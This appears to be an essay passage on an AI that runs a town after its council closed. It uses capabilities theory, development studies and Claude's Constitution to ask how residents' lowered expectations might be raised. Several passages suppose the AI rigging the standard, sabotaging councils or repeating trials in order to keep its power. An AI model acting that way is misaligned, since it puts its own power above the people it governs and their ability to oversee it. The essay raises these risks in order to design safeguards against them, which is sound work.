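Her freedom *Q* is the set of all the bundles she could achieve. London and Heidari evaluate each bundle in two ways. The function *r*(*b*) rates how far a bundle gives her access to basic capabilities, for which they use Nussbaum's ten, and θ sets a minimum for each capability. Her *real* freedom *Q*\* contains only the bundles that meet every minimum. The function *v*(*b*) rates a bundle by her own considered values, with a separate scale for each of her goals, so nobody has to combine her family life and her career into a single number.

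An AI meaningfully helps a person if it improves her real freedom or the best lives available to her, as judged by her own values. Other benefits may be trivial. For example, a smart speaker that saves someone from reaching for her phone adds to *Q*, but for most people it improves neither their real freedom nor the best lives available to them.

Suppose we score each of the nurse's capabilities from 0 to 10 and set every minimum at 4. The best life open to her scores 8 or more on nine of them, but no life open to her scores above 2 on control over her environment. Then *Q*\* is empty, and London and Heidari hold that everyone is entitled to a non-empty *Q*\*. A council that raised her score for control to 5 would be among the most significant kinds of help. But if the minimum for control is 2, she already has real freedom, and a council is unlikely to help her much, since she doesn't value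 it. So how much a council would help her depends on that minimum, which neither her wants nor the mathematics determines.

The two evaluations can also conflict. In the model, an interaction is impermissible if it removes someone's option of living a life that is among the best by their own values and leaves them no option as good. If the nurse's most valued life depends on the buses, and a council would run them badly, reopening the council could lift her above a social minimum and still be impermissible. London and Heidari consider their model's ability to express conflicts between a social minimum and what people value a strength.

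They also say when a helper may override a competent adult for her own good. In their example, two friends are talking on a subway platform. One of them wants to go uptown but absent-mindedly boards a downtown train, and the other drags him off it. This is justified paternalism because it meets four conditions:

- The helper knows what the person would choose if he thought about it with full information and by his own values.
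- He is missing some fact that would lead him to choose it.
- There is no time to tell him.
- The burden on him is no greater than what he stands to lose, so the helper may pull him off the train but may not injure him.

An AI that reopened the council for the nurse's own good would fail this test. It knows of no fact that would make her want a council, given her present values, and if there were one, it would have had forty years to tell her. The AI could still reopen the council on different grounds, either because people are entitled to one or for the sake of the one in ten.

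The model's main weakness in dealing with adaptation is that it treats a person's values as fixed. London and Heidari leave changes in values to later work. They can distinguish the nurse's considered values from a passing whim, but not from the values she would have had if she had grown up with a council. Only the minimum standard protects her against that kind of loss. They intend their criteria to give ethicists and engineers a common vocabulary, not to be automated.

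Emanuele Ratti and Mark Graves also build on capabilities in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), applying them to auditing AI tools in medicine. Doctors and patients already agree fairly well on what a medical tool should help people do, whereas the people in the town have not agreed on how much political control is enough.

### Who would write the standard for an AI?

The AI has to give up some of its power if it sets the minimum for political control at 4, but it can keep all its power if it sets the minimum at 2. It is therefore as poorly suited to setting the standard alone as it is to judging the residents' contentment.

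At present, developers write most of the standard. The clearest published example is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training its models. Several Claude models are listed among its authors, so an AI has already had some part in writing its own standard. The document directs Claude to respect a user's right to decide about matters "within their own life and purview", and to care about her long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests without being paternalistic. It also says that Claude should not try to make people rely on it, and that whether their reliance is acceptable depends largely on whether they would endorse it on reflection.

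These principles are for an assistant that helps individual users, so they fit the town less well. Whether to have a council is not within any one resident's purview. The nurse would probably endorse her reliance on the AI on reflection, for the same reasons she would pass Colburn's test. Someone who believes that flourishing requires self-government will also interpret "flourishing" differently from someone who doesn't.

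Askell and colleagues do give a reason for human control that doesn't depend on the residents' flourishing. Training is imperfect and a model could have harmful values without anyone knowing, so they give the highest priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI during the current period. By that reasoning, someone should be able to check and correct the town's AI even if every resident is better off leaving the work to it. But the overseer could be the developer or a national regulator, so this doesn't necessarily give the residents a vote.

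Askell and colleagues expect to revise the text and admit that parts of it may later look deeply wrong. In *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues recommend that Anthropic base its undefined ethical terms on human rights law, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which would make the standard less dependent on one company. The Declaration includes a right to take part in the government of one's country, though it doesn't mention towns. But the residents would have had no part in drafting either the Declaration or Anthropic's principles.

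Sen thought the people concerned should decide which capabilities matter. In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004), he accepted listing capabilities for a particular purpose, but he refused to endorse one fixed list that theorists had drawn up without public discussion. What belongs on a list depends on its purpose and on what people come to understand and value. When India became independent in 1947, he wrote, it was reasonable to concentrate on basic schooling and health and not to worry much about whether everyone could communicate across the country. The internet has since made that ability important to nearly all Indians, and a list that theorists had fixed in 1947 would have left it out.

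Under Sen's approach, the AI would ask all the residents to discuss what everyone in the town, including people not yet born, should be able to do, rather than ask each resident whether she wants the council back. The nurse might not want to vote herself and still think that her children should be able to.

Robeyns raised the difficulty that people with low expectations may leave things off the list. Discussion can help where a survey cannot, because one resident may mention something that had not occurred to the others. But it works only if people can speak without fear, hear from those who disagree and get information that the AI has not selected for them. The AI can meet this thin standard without deciding whether self-government is part of a good life. If the residents argued about self-government for a year under those conditions and still left it off their list, the AI would have a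 much better reason than it has now to keep the council closed, provided that the next generation could take up the argument again.

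## How can lowered expectations be raised without dictating the result?

For Sen's public discussion to work, residents would need to be able to imagine the town being run differently, and after forty years few of them have had reason to try. Someone would first have to widen their sense of what is possible without telling them what to conclude. Development workers and economists have tried this with people much poorer than the town's residents, and in a few cases they have measured the results.

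### Teaching people to complain

The malnourished women whom Nussbaum met in Andhra Pradesh had seen nothing wrong with having no clean water, teachers or bus service until a government programme set out to change their minds. They then began protesting to the local government, washing more often and keeping flies off their food, all before they were in decent health.

The programme would have failed by the town AI's satisfaction score, since the women were far more discontented after it than before. Nussbaum counts the discontent as progress, partly because the women were happy with the changes and would not have gone back to their old way of living. Her evidence is thin in one respect, because she spoke to the women after the programme, when they may have learned to describe their earlier selves in its terms, and she had no similar village without a programme for comparison. But dirty water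 makes people ill whether or not they accurately remember what they used to think of it.

An AI that copied the programme would be teaching people to complain about the AI itself. In Andhra Pradesh, the women complained to the local government, which could at least argue with whoever ran the programme. The town's AI would both run the programme and handle the complaints, and it would have to treat a rise in complaints as a sign that the teaching had worked. It would also have less to teach. A village can check that flies carry disease by covering its food and seeing who falls ill, but no comparable fact would show the thirty-year-old nurse that she needs a council.

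### Asking before diagnosing

Khader also wants public institutions to intervene when people have adapted to bad conditions, but through what *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* calls a deliberative perfectionist approach. It is perfectionist because it assumes some ways of living are better for people whether or not they want them. It is deliberative because field workers have to work out with the people concerned what, if anything, is wrong and what to do about it.

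Suppose a mother keeps her daughter home from school. A field worker may suspect that the mother no longer values education for girls, but that suspicion only justifies starting a conversation. The mother might say that men harass girls on the road. In that case her preference is not the problem, and the village needs an escort or a nearer school. Or she might say that schooling is wasted on girls. The worker can then look for something she already cares about, such as having someone in the house who can read a medicine label, and discuss with her what it implies for her daughter's schooling.

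Field workers can easily fool themselves in such conversations. In *Beyond Inadvertent Ventriloquism* (2020), Khader describes a kind of paternalism in which helpers unknowingly replace someone's judgement with their own because they have trouble telling what they want for her from what is good for her. Khader thinks development work constantly tempts people to do this. To counter it, she recommends habits from the ethics of care, such as thinking about the particular person, being honest about one's own motives, and understanding how a choice fits into that person's life story. She is also wary of claims that poor women cannot imagine other futures, which she observes in *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?* have become a staple of writing about the global South.

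In the town, the AI would do better to ask the nurse about the night buses than about self-government. If she says the last bus leaves before her shift ends, the AI can change the timetable itself or ask whether she would like to help draw up the next one. She may sensibly prefer that the AI just change it, but the invitation to help offers her something she has never had, in a form she can judge.

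Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, describes a similar role for AI systems that advise individuals. Such an adviser could keep adjusting to whatever its user now values, which Lang calls chasing the horizon, or hold on to the values she started with, which Lang calls dropping anchor. Lang argues that it should reason with her. It should point out where her behaviour doesn't match her stated values, ask whether she has changed her mind or merely lapsed, and not go along with a radical change unless something equally radical explains it. It should have more authority than a flatterer but never decide for her.

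Lang assumes that people choose their adviser in a market, which the town's residents cannot do. Since the AI gains from their contentment, they would need a different adviser, human or artificial, to discuss the AI's own position, and they would have to choose it themselves.

### An option people may ignore

A benefactor can also change what people are able to do without trying to change what they want. This is the purpose of Nussbaum's rule that governments should secure capabilities and let people decide whether to use them. She still expects opportunities to change people's wants indirectly, because people who have some education and are not afraid will probably form better-informed wants.

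The rule works well for worship or reading, which one person can take up whatever the neighbours do. Governing a town depends on other people, because if nobody stands for the council, even those who want one lack the capability. But a council doesn't need everyone to take part. In a town of 20,000 adults, one in ten is 2,000 people, which is enough to fill a dozen seats without making the nurse vote.

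New opportunities don't always lead to new wants. *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* discusses women who still prefer subordination to men after receiving small loans meant to empower them. The essay finds that neither Nussbaum's account of adaptation nor Baber's account of rational choice under constraint explains some of these women's preferences well, and it proposes an explanation based on the recognition people get from others. If a woman's standing among her neighbours depends on deferring to her husband, a loan doesn't give her another source of standing. Similarly, a resident whom everyone likes because she never complains is unlikely to start complaining because the town hall has reopened.

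### Women at the head of village councils

A 1993 Indian law reserved leadership positions for women in randomly selected village councils, creating something close to an experiment on what people come to expect when they see someone like them in power. *Female Leadership Raises Aspirations and Educational Attainment for Girls* (Beaman, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) compares villages that had had a reserved position with villages that had not, using 8,453 surveys of adolescents aged 11 to 15 and their parents in 495 villages in West Bengal.

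Parents had higher aspirations for their sons than for their daughters, and adolescent boys had higher aspirations for themselves than girls did. In villages where the law had required a woman leader for two election cycles, this gap was 20% smaller among parents and 32% smaller among adolescents than in villages that had never had the requirement, though most of it remained. Girls in the villages with the requirement had also caught up with boys in schooling and spent less time on household chores.

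Nobody had told the girls to want more. Beaman and colleagues found no evidence that young women's job opportunities had changed, and concluded that the girls were mainly responding to a role model. However, *The Future in Mind* (Bernard, Dercon and colleagues, 2014) points out that women leaders may also have run their villages differently, for example by providing other public goods.

The effects took time. In an IMF (2013) article about the research, members of the team reported that voters came to see women as much more effective leaders, but only after repeated exposure to women leaders. In *Powerful women and aspirations in India*, Beaman, Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that after ten years of quotas, women were more likely to stand for and win seats on councils that had been required to have a woman leader in the previous two elections.

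The law left the girls free to want what they liked, but it overrode the voters in those villages, who could have only a woman as leader. If the government had asked the villagers first, many might have said no and never had the experience that changed their minds. The AI has a weaker case for reopening the town's council without asking, because nobody in the town elected it, whereas Indian voters had elected the parliament that passed the law and could elect another to repeal it.

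People's sense of what is possible can also widen without anyone intending it. *Policies and interventions to remove gender‐related barriers to girls' school participation*, a systematic review, describes a study by Jensen and Oster of women in five Indian states from 2001 to 2003. Cable companies presumably brought television to villages only to gain subscribers, but after it arrived, attitudes to gender became more egalitarian and fewer girls dropped out of school, with no such change for boys. Jensen and Oster suspected that seeing life outside the village caused the changes, but thought this needed more research.

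### Four short films in Doba

Bernard and colleagues tested the effect of examples more directly in Doba, a remote and very poor district of Ethiopia. In late 2010, they randomly divided 18 households from each of 64 villages into three groups. One group received tickets to four fifteen-minute documentaries, another received tickets to an hour of television comedy about rural life, and the third only answered surveys. In each documentary, someone from a similar district described how they had got out of poverty, for example by starting a small business or farming differently. The films included no advice to do the same, and the researchers gave viewers no money or training.

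At the start, the typical respondent had an income of 4,000 birr a year (about $237), aspired to 20,000 and expected to reach 12,000 within ten years. This partly supports Khader's suspicion of the claim that poor people can't imagine another future, although even an income of 20,000 birr would leave a person poor.

The researchers measured aspirations for income, wealth, social status and children's schooling. Each respondent divided twenty beans among the four to show how much each mattered. If *a* is a person's aspiration on one dimension *k*, μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of everyone's aspirations on it, and *w* is the weight from her beans, her overall score is:

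*A* = Σ *w*ₖ (*a*ₖ − μₖ) / σₖ

A woman's high hopes for her children's schooling raise her score more if she cares more about schooling. This is a good way to measure people's aspirations on their own terms, but it covers only the aspirations the researchers included. Participants could not use their beans to show how much they cared about having a say in how officials ran the district, because it was not an option.

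Six months later, aspirations had risen among people invited to the documentaries but not in the other groups. They rose most among people who already aspired to more. If the same is true in the town, films about councils would raise the aspirations of the neighbour who is cross about the swimming pool more than the nurse's.

Bernard, Dercon and colleagues (2026) published the five-year results under the same title, after finding 96% of the households again. Dollar amounts are adjusted for local prices.

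| Five years later | Survey-only group | Difference in the documentary group |
|---|---|---|
| Work per adult on a typical day at harvest | 326 minutes | 28 minutes more |
| Household spending on schooling | $19 | $7 more |
| Children aged 16 to 20 who had finished primary school, per household | 0.07 | 0.09 more |
| Months in the past year with difficulty meeting food needs | 2.7 | 0.33 fewer |
| Own life on a ladder from 1 (worst possible) to 10 (best) | 4.8 | 0.22 higher |

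On combined measures, the documentary group was ahead by 0.21 standard deviations in farm investment, 0.25 in education and 0.15 in living standards. The differences are modest, but large for an hour of film. The group's aspirations were also still higher than those of both other groups. People did not become frustrated and give up, as some theories predict they would when their hopes are raised. But they took nearly 50 minutes less leisure a day, and they were not measurably happier.

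Bernard and colleagues caution that the films may not have the same effect elsewhere. They chose Doba because it was so cut off from the media that even one screening was a memorable event, and similar experiments in other places have had mixed results. It is also unclear how much the higher aspirations caused the investment. The researchers suggest that people may have tried something new, seen it work and then aimed higher. In that case, experience would have changed their wants at least as much as the films did, and an AI that only told people about councils would leave out the more important part, the experience of trying something.

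The films also gave a selective picture of how people get ahead. Their subjects succeeded through determination and hard work, largely without government help. None got ahead by marching to a government office to demand clean water, as the women of Andhra Pradesh did. An AI could raise the residents' expectations just as selectively, by showing them inspiring films about people who opened bakeries but none about people who took power back from an AI.

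### Would anyone go back?

People who are pleased with their new wants may have learned something, or may just have adapted again. Elster's rough test for which had happened was to imagine sending a person back to their old circumstances. Nussbaum relies on a version we can call the one-way test, which counts a change as an improvement if people who have lived both ways do not want to go back.

Nussbaum thinks the most important changes pass this test. Women who learn to read find it valuable and even delightful, and don't wish to lose the ability. The same is true of better health, standing up to a violent husband and gaining political liberties, and nobody could plausibly tell Vasanti's story in reverse. Nussbaum admits that her focus on women in self-help groups gives her account an optimistic slant. But the test can rule things out, because living close to nature, a capability on her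 own list, fails it. People who are used to living that way can apparently get used to living without it, and vice versa, and she says this should lower our confidence that it belongs on the list.

Some women do return to the veil, or leave paid work to return to the home. Nussbaum replies that they are changing what they do but keeping the right to do otherwise, so a woman who returns to the veil can still take it off. It would count against the test only if women who had experienced the full range of capabilities, and were well informed and unafraid, wanted to deny those capabilities to all women. Hamida Khala regretted unveiling but opposed making the veil compulsory, so her case does not count against the test.

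Iran is a harder case, because experienced women there apparently did campaign for general restrictions. Nussbaum thinks it very unlikely that they foresaw or wanted the repressive regime that followed, and says the regime has been unstable because it thwarts central capabilities. But it was still in power more than twenty years after her book appeared, so any instability was slow to take effect. Her conditions also make the test hard to fail, since one can nearly always say that a person who wants to go back was misinformed or afraid.

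At least one resident of the town seems to meet those conditions. The councillor's former colleague has held office, has studied forty years of the AI's budgets and has no obvious reason to be afraid, and he would keep the council closed for everyone. Nussbaum might answer that he is giving up one institution, not political liberty itself. That would be a fair reply if the country around the town still holds elections.

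Nussbaum raises a more basic objection herself. If desires are so easy to shape, any political system could be justified by the desires it has formed. She replies that culture shapes people powerfully but not completely. As the Greek philosopher Sextus Empiricus observed, no argument can convince a hungry person that he isn't hungry. Desires for food, health, security, mobility and the use of reason are fairly permanent, so a regime can blunt them but not remove them. She adds that human nature also includes aggression, so someone still has to judge which lasting desires deserve support.

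This reply is convincing for clean water, since the women of Andhra Pradesh physically needed it before any programme arrived. It is less convincing for a council. In the last pages of her chapter, Nussbaum writes that people want food, shelter, stability and "perhaps even liberty" for themselves, and most of the dispute in the town is about liberty, the one want she qualifies with "perhaps".

Nussbaum adds in the same pages that people who want more for themselves also need others to be willing to grant it. In Tagore's story *Haimanti*, a young husband loves his wife and knows that his family's cruelty is destroying her health. He could leave with her, but he obeys his father, and she dies. Nussbaum concludes that in their relations with others, some people are just their habits, with no freer self underneath. The nine in ten could be in a milder version of the husband's position. They might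 understand why their neighbours want a council and still not take the trouble to let them have one.

### Convenience passes too

Drivers who have used satellite navigation rarely want to go back to paper maps. It may well have improved their lives, but they are reluctant partly because many of them can no longer find their way without it. People also cling to what they have for other reasons. Nussbaum remarks that privileged people used to pampering may be unusually discontented when it stops. She also cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on the endowment effect, the tendency to value the same object more when we own it than when we could buy it.

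If most of the older residents are among the nine in ten, then most people who have lived under both the council and the AI don't want to go back to the council. Closing it would then count as an improvement by the one-way test, and the AI could cite the test in its own favour as easily as Nussbaum cites it in favour of literacy.

The test is more informative if people change in both directions:

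| People who went from a council to the AI | People who went from the AI to a council | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Don't want to go back | Don't want to go back | People prefer what they are used to, whichever it is |
| Don't want to go back | Want to go back | AI rule suits them better, or they can't manage without it |
| Want to go back | Don't want to go back | A council suits them better |
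| Want to go back | Want to go back | Each group remembers its past too fondly, or both changes went badly |

Nobody in the town has yet switched from the AI's rule to a council's, so the AI cannot tell whether the residents prefer its rule or are merely used to it. If some residents tried a council and wanted to go back, the AI would still need to rule out dependence by giving them time to relearn how to run things. Similarly, a driver who gets lost on the first evening without a satnav is mostly out of practice, and would need something like a month with a map before still preferring the satnav counted as a considered preference.

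### A trial in the town

The AI could begin by letting the neighbour and anyone else who is annoyed about the swimming pool manage it, with their own budget and help from someone who has run one elsewhere. The AI would have to give up its power to reverse their decisions, because if it kept a veto, they would have little more than another way of telling it what they want.

If the pool survived, the AI could ask the town to agree to a larger trial. Six of its twelve districts, drawn by lot, would elect small councils to look after local parks and spend a tenth of the town's budget, while the other six stayed as they were. Some residents who don't want a permanent council might accept one with an end date. Drawing lots matters because volunteers would come mostly from the one in ten who already want a council, and because the other six districts would show how much opinion changed without councils.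 Someone other than the AI should divide the money and equipment, since an AI that wanted to stay in charge could give the councils buildings in poor repair.

The trial should probably last for two terms, because Indian voters changed their minds about women leaders only after repeated exposure, and the town's first councillors will be bad at the job. It also has to be easy to undo, so the AI would stay ready to take the work back, and a district's residents could vote to end their trial early. When the trial ended, each district would have to choose between the two arrangements, because whichever one continued by default would benefit from people's attachment to what they have.

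Meanwhile, the residents would need information that the AI doesn't control. It could pay for a newspaper and for visits to towns with councils, but the residents should choose the editor and the destinations. The Ethiopian study suggests that the nurse might learn more from a nurse in a similar town than from a professor of politics. But the researchers told their audience only that they would see an entertainment show. That was reasonable in an experiment, but it would be manipulative if a government did it. The town's residents should know why they are being shown other towns, and should hear about councils that went bankrupt as well as ones that flourished.

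Someone independent would then ask again, by secret ballot. Suppose support for a council has risen from 10% to 40% in the six districts that had one, and from 10% to 15% in the others. Roughly 25 points of the 30-point rise in the six districts would come from living with a council, and 5 from the newspaper or whatever else affected the whole town. Inexperience would explain part of why nine in ten people originally didn't want a council, but six in ten of those who had lived with one for two terms would still not want one.

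The AI should accept that answer. If it kept running trials until the residents said yes, it would still be dictating the result, so it should announce in advance how long the trial will last and what will follow from each outcome, much as Bernard and colleagues registered their plan for the five-year data before analysing them. Any district where a majority wanted to keep its council could do so. Elsewhere, residents would need a way to call a later vote without the AI's consent, because some might change their minds and those who were children during the trial would not yet have refused anything.

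### Choosing what to try

The AI's values, or its designers', still affect this procedure. Those values led it to test whether people miss governing themselves, but not whether they miss a shared religion or working the land, which earlier generations also considered essential to a decent life. The procedure also assumes that people judge better after trying something than before, which someone who values the town's settled habits might deny. And residents who wanted no part in the trial would still spend two terms with parks run by beginners.

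The AI could let residents make some of these choices. It could give them twenty beans and a blank sheet of paper, and let them name the things that matter to them as well as weigh them. The neighbour might write down the swimming pool, and a few older people would add the council. But the nurse can name only what occurs to her, so someone would still have to suggest things she had never thought of and decide which to suggest first.
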